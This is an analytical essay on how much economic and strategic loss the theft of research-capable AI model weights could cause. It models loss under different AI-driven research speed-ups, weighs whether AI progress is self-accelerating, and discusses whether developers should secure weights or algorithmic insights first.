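In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner described the most extreme case, in which China steals the weights of a model that can do the work of AI researchers just before its American owner uses that model to accelerate its own progress. China could then automate its research too, and the American lead would vanish even if China had previously been far behind. Aschenbrenner was especially concerned about the effect on safety, because a country with a lead of one or two years can slow down and check whether its systems are safe without losing its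 lead, but a country with a lead of a month or two probably can't.

Dean makes a similar argument in his forecast for the AI 2027 scenario. He assumes that Chinese developers are about six months behind American ones. That lead matters more once AI speeds up research, because the leader can use it to get further ahead. Dean expected the lead's growing importance to persuade American companies to protect their weights better in 2026. In the scenario, China still steals the leading company's best model in early 2027, and the company moves to level 4 only after the theft.

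Both arguments assume that the thief has enough computing power to run a research model and test its ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. A criminal group with a few hundred chips would gain little from a stolen research model, but a large state-backed developer might gain a great deal.

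### How fast the advantage could grow

Nobody has measured g, but estimates of how much AI speeds up research suggest a range. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. If a stolen model made the thief's research m times as fast, it would add (m − 1) × 1.1 to that rate, and the table uses this increase as g. This conversion is rough because it treats the commercial value of an advantage as proportional to the efficiency of the thief's algorithms.

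| Speed of the thief's research | g | Loss if growth lasts one year | Loss if growth never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | $0.46 billion | $0.46 billion |
| 1.4 times as fast | 0.4 | $0.55 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Twice as fast | 1.1 | $0.77 billion | $0.93 billion |
| 2.4 times as fast | 1.5 | $0.96 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 3 times as fast | 2.2 | $1.48 billion | No finite value |

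The most recent evidence is close to the middle row. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A thief who got the same speed-up from a stolen model would cause roughly twice the loss in the original example.

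Anthropic's own assessments had been more cautious until then. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In September, it reported no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. But that month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. AI's contribution may have grown quickly in the autumn, or METR may have measured it differently.

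Growth in the amount of code AI writes overstates the growth in research speed. Cunningham and his co-authors cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code had originally taken half of all research time and now took an eighth as long, research as a whole would be only 1.8 times as fast, because other work would become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's staff were already struggling to review all the code Claude produced.

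Computing power also limits the benefit. AI Lab Watch guesses that an AI that helped as much as making every employee ten times faster would make overall progress only about three times as fast. Anthropic's researchers estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the same relationship holds for smaller gains, that would make progress 1.9 times as fast, which agrees well with METR's finding. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Cunningham and colleagues consider the survey figure very likely too high.

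### Is AI progress feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with extra research effort, how much a better model adds to research effort, and how much the model improves with better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1.

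They set the return on research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They estimate that raising algorithmic efficiency by 1% adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to accelerate by itself, each additional point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065).

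The best available estimate is that each additional point in a model's score raises researchers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. If researchers are now four times as productive, each point has multiplied their productivity by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which imply only 2% to 4% per point.

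On this evidence, AI progress does not yet speed up further progress enough to accelerate indefinitely. But the effect of each point may be rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the average effect since February 2025 could be too low for the latest models.

A theft can cause a large loss even below the 15% threshold, because a thief with weaker models suddenly gains a much better one. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, stealing a model that scores eight points more than the thief's own would make the thief's researchers about twice as productive. Under the limits on computing power that AI Lab Watch assumes, their overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast, and the loss in the running example would rise by about a quarter. This estimate is reasonable for a competitor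 as far behind as the average open-weight developer. A thief with no useful research AI before the theft would gain more.

Growth above the threshold probably wouldn't last forever either. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others. If training requires two equally expensive steps and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress then slows until AI can improve the other step too. In the table, limiting the growth to one year keeps the loss below $1.5 billion even if research is three times as fast.

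Faster research also makes stolen weights obsolete sooner. If every leading developer worked three times as fast, a four-month half-life might shrink to about six weeks. With a g of 2.2, the loss would then be only $0.24 billion. Stealing a research model is most valuable when few other developers have one, so the danger is greatest just after one company takes a clear lead.

### Weights first, then insights

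Research-capable models change which assets a developer should protect first. In the running example, the theft of a method with a two-year half-life costs $2.24 billion. The theft of weights costs more than that if they make the thief's research at least 2.6 times as fast and the growth doesn't stop. Faster research would also shorten the method's half-life. If competitors replaced or rediscovered methods three times as quickly, the half-life would fall to eight months and the loss to $0.88 billion.

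Some people who discuss AI security online therefore argue that once AI makes research staff about ten times as productive, a developer needs level 5 protection for its weights first and for its insights soon afterwards. A thief can put thousands of copies of the model to work immediately, while leaked insights become a bigger loss each month because the developer is discovering them much faster. Ten times the productivity corresponds to research that is about three times as fast, and at that speed the loss in the table is no longer finite.

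This order is compatible with Aschenbrenner's, because he put insights first at a time when no weights could automate research. In Dean's scenario, weights come first, with American weights reaching level 5 in late 2027 and insights following in 2028.

Anthropic is taking steps in roughly this order. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights.

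Another of Anthropic's new rules makes early protection more important. The Straits Times reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. The pause is meant to stop AI progress from accelerating out of control, but a thief wouldn't have to observe it. Someone who copied the weights on the first day of a 90-day pause could use the model for research almost three months before its owner did.

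Critics of the plan for level 5 doubt that any developer could protect a file in daily use from a determined state for two years. They expect companies to reject the necessary isolation because it would nearly halt their work. If the critics are right, developers and governments should also prepare for a successful theft, for example by repairing vulnerable software before attackers can use a stolen model against it. This would reduce the harm from cyberattacks, but it wouldn't undo the thief's research gains.
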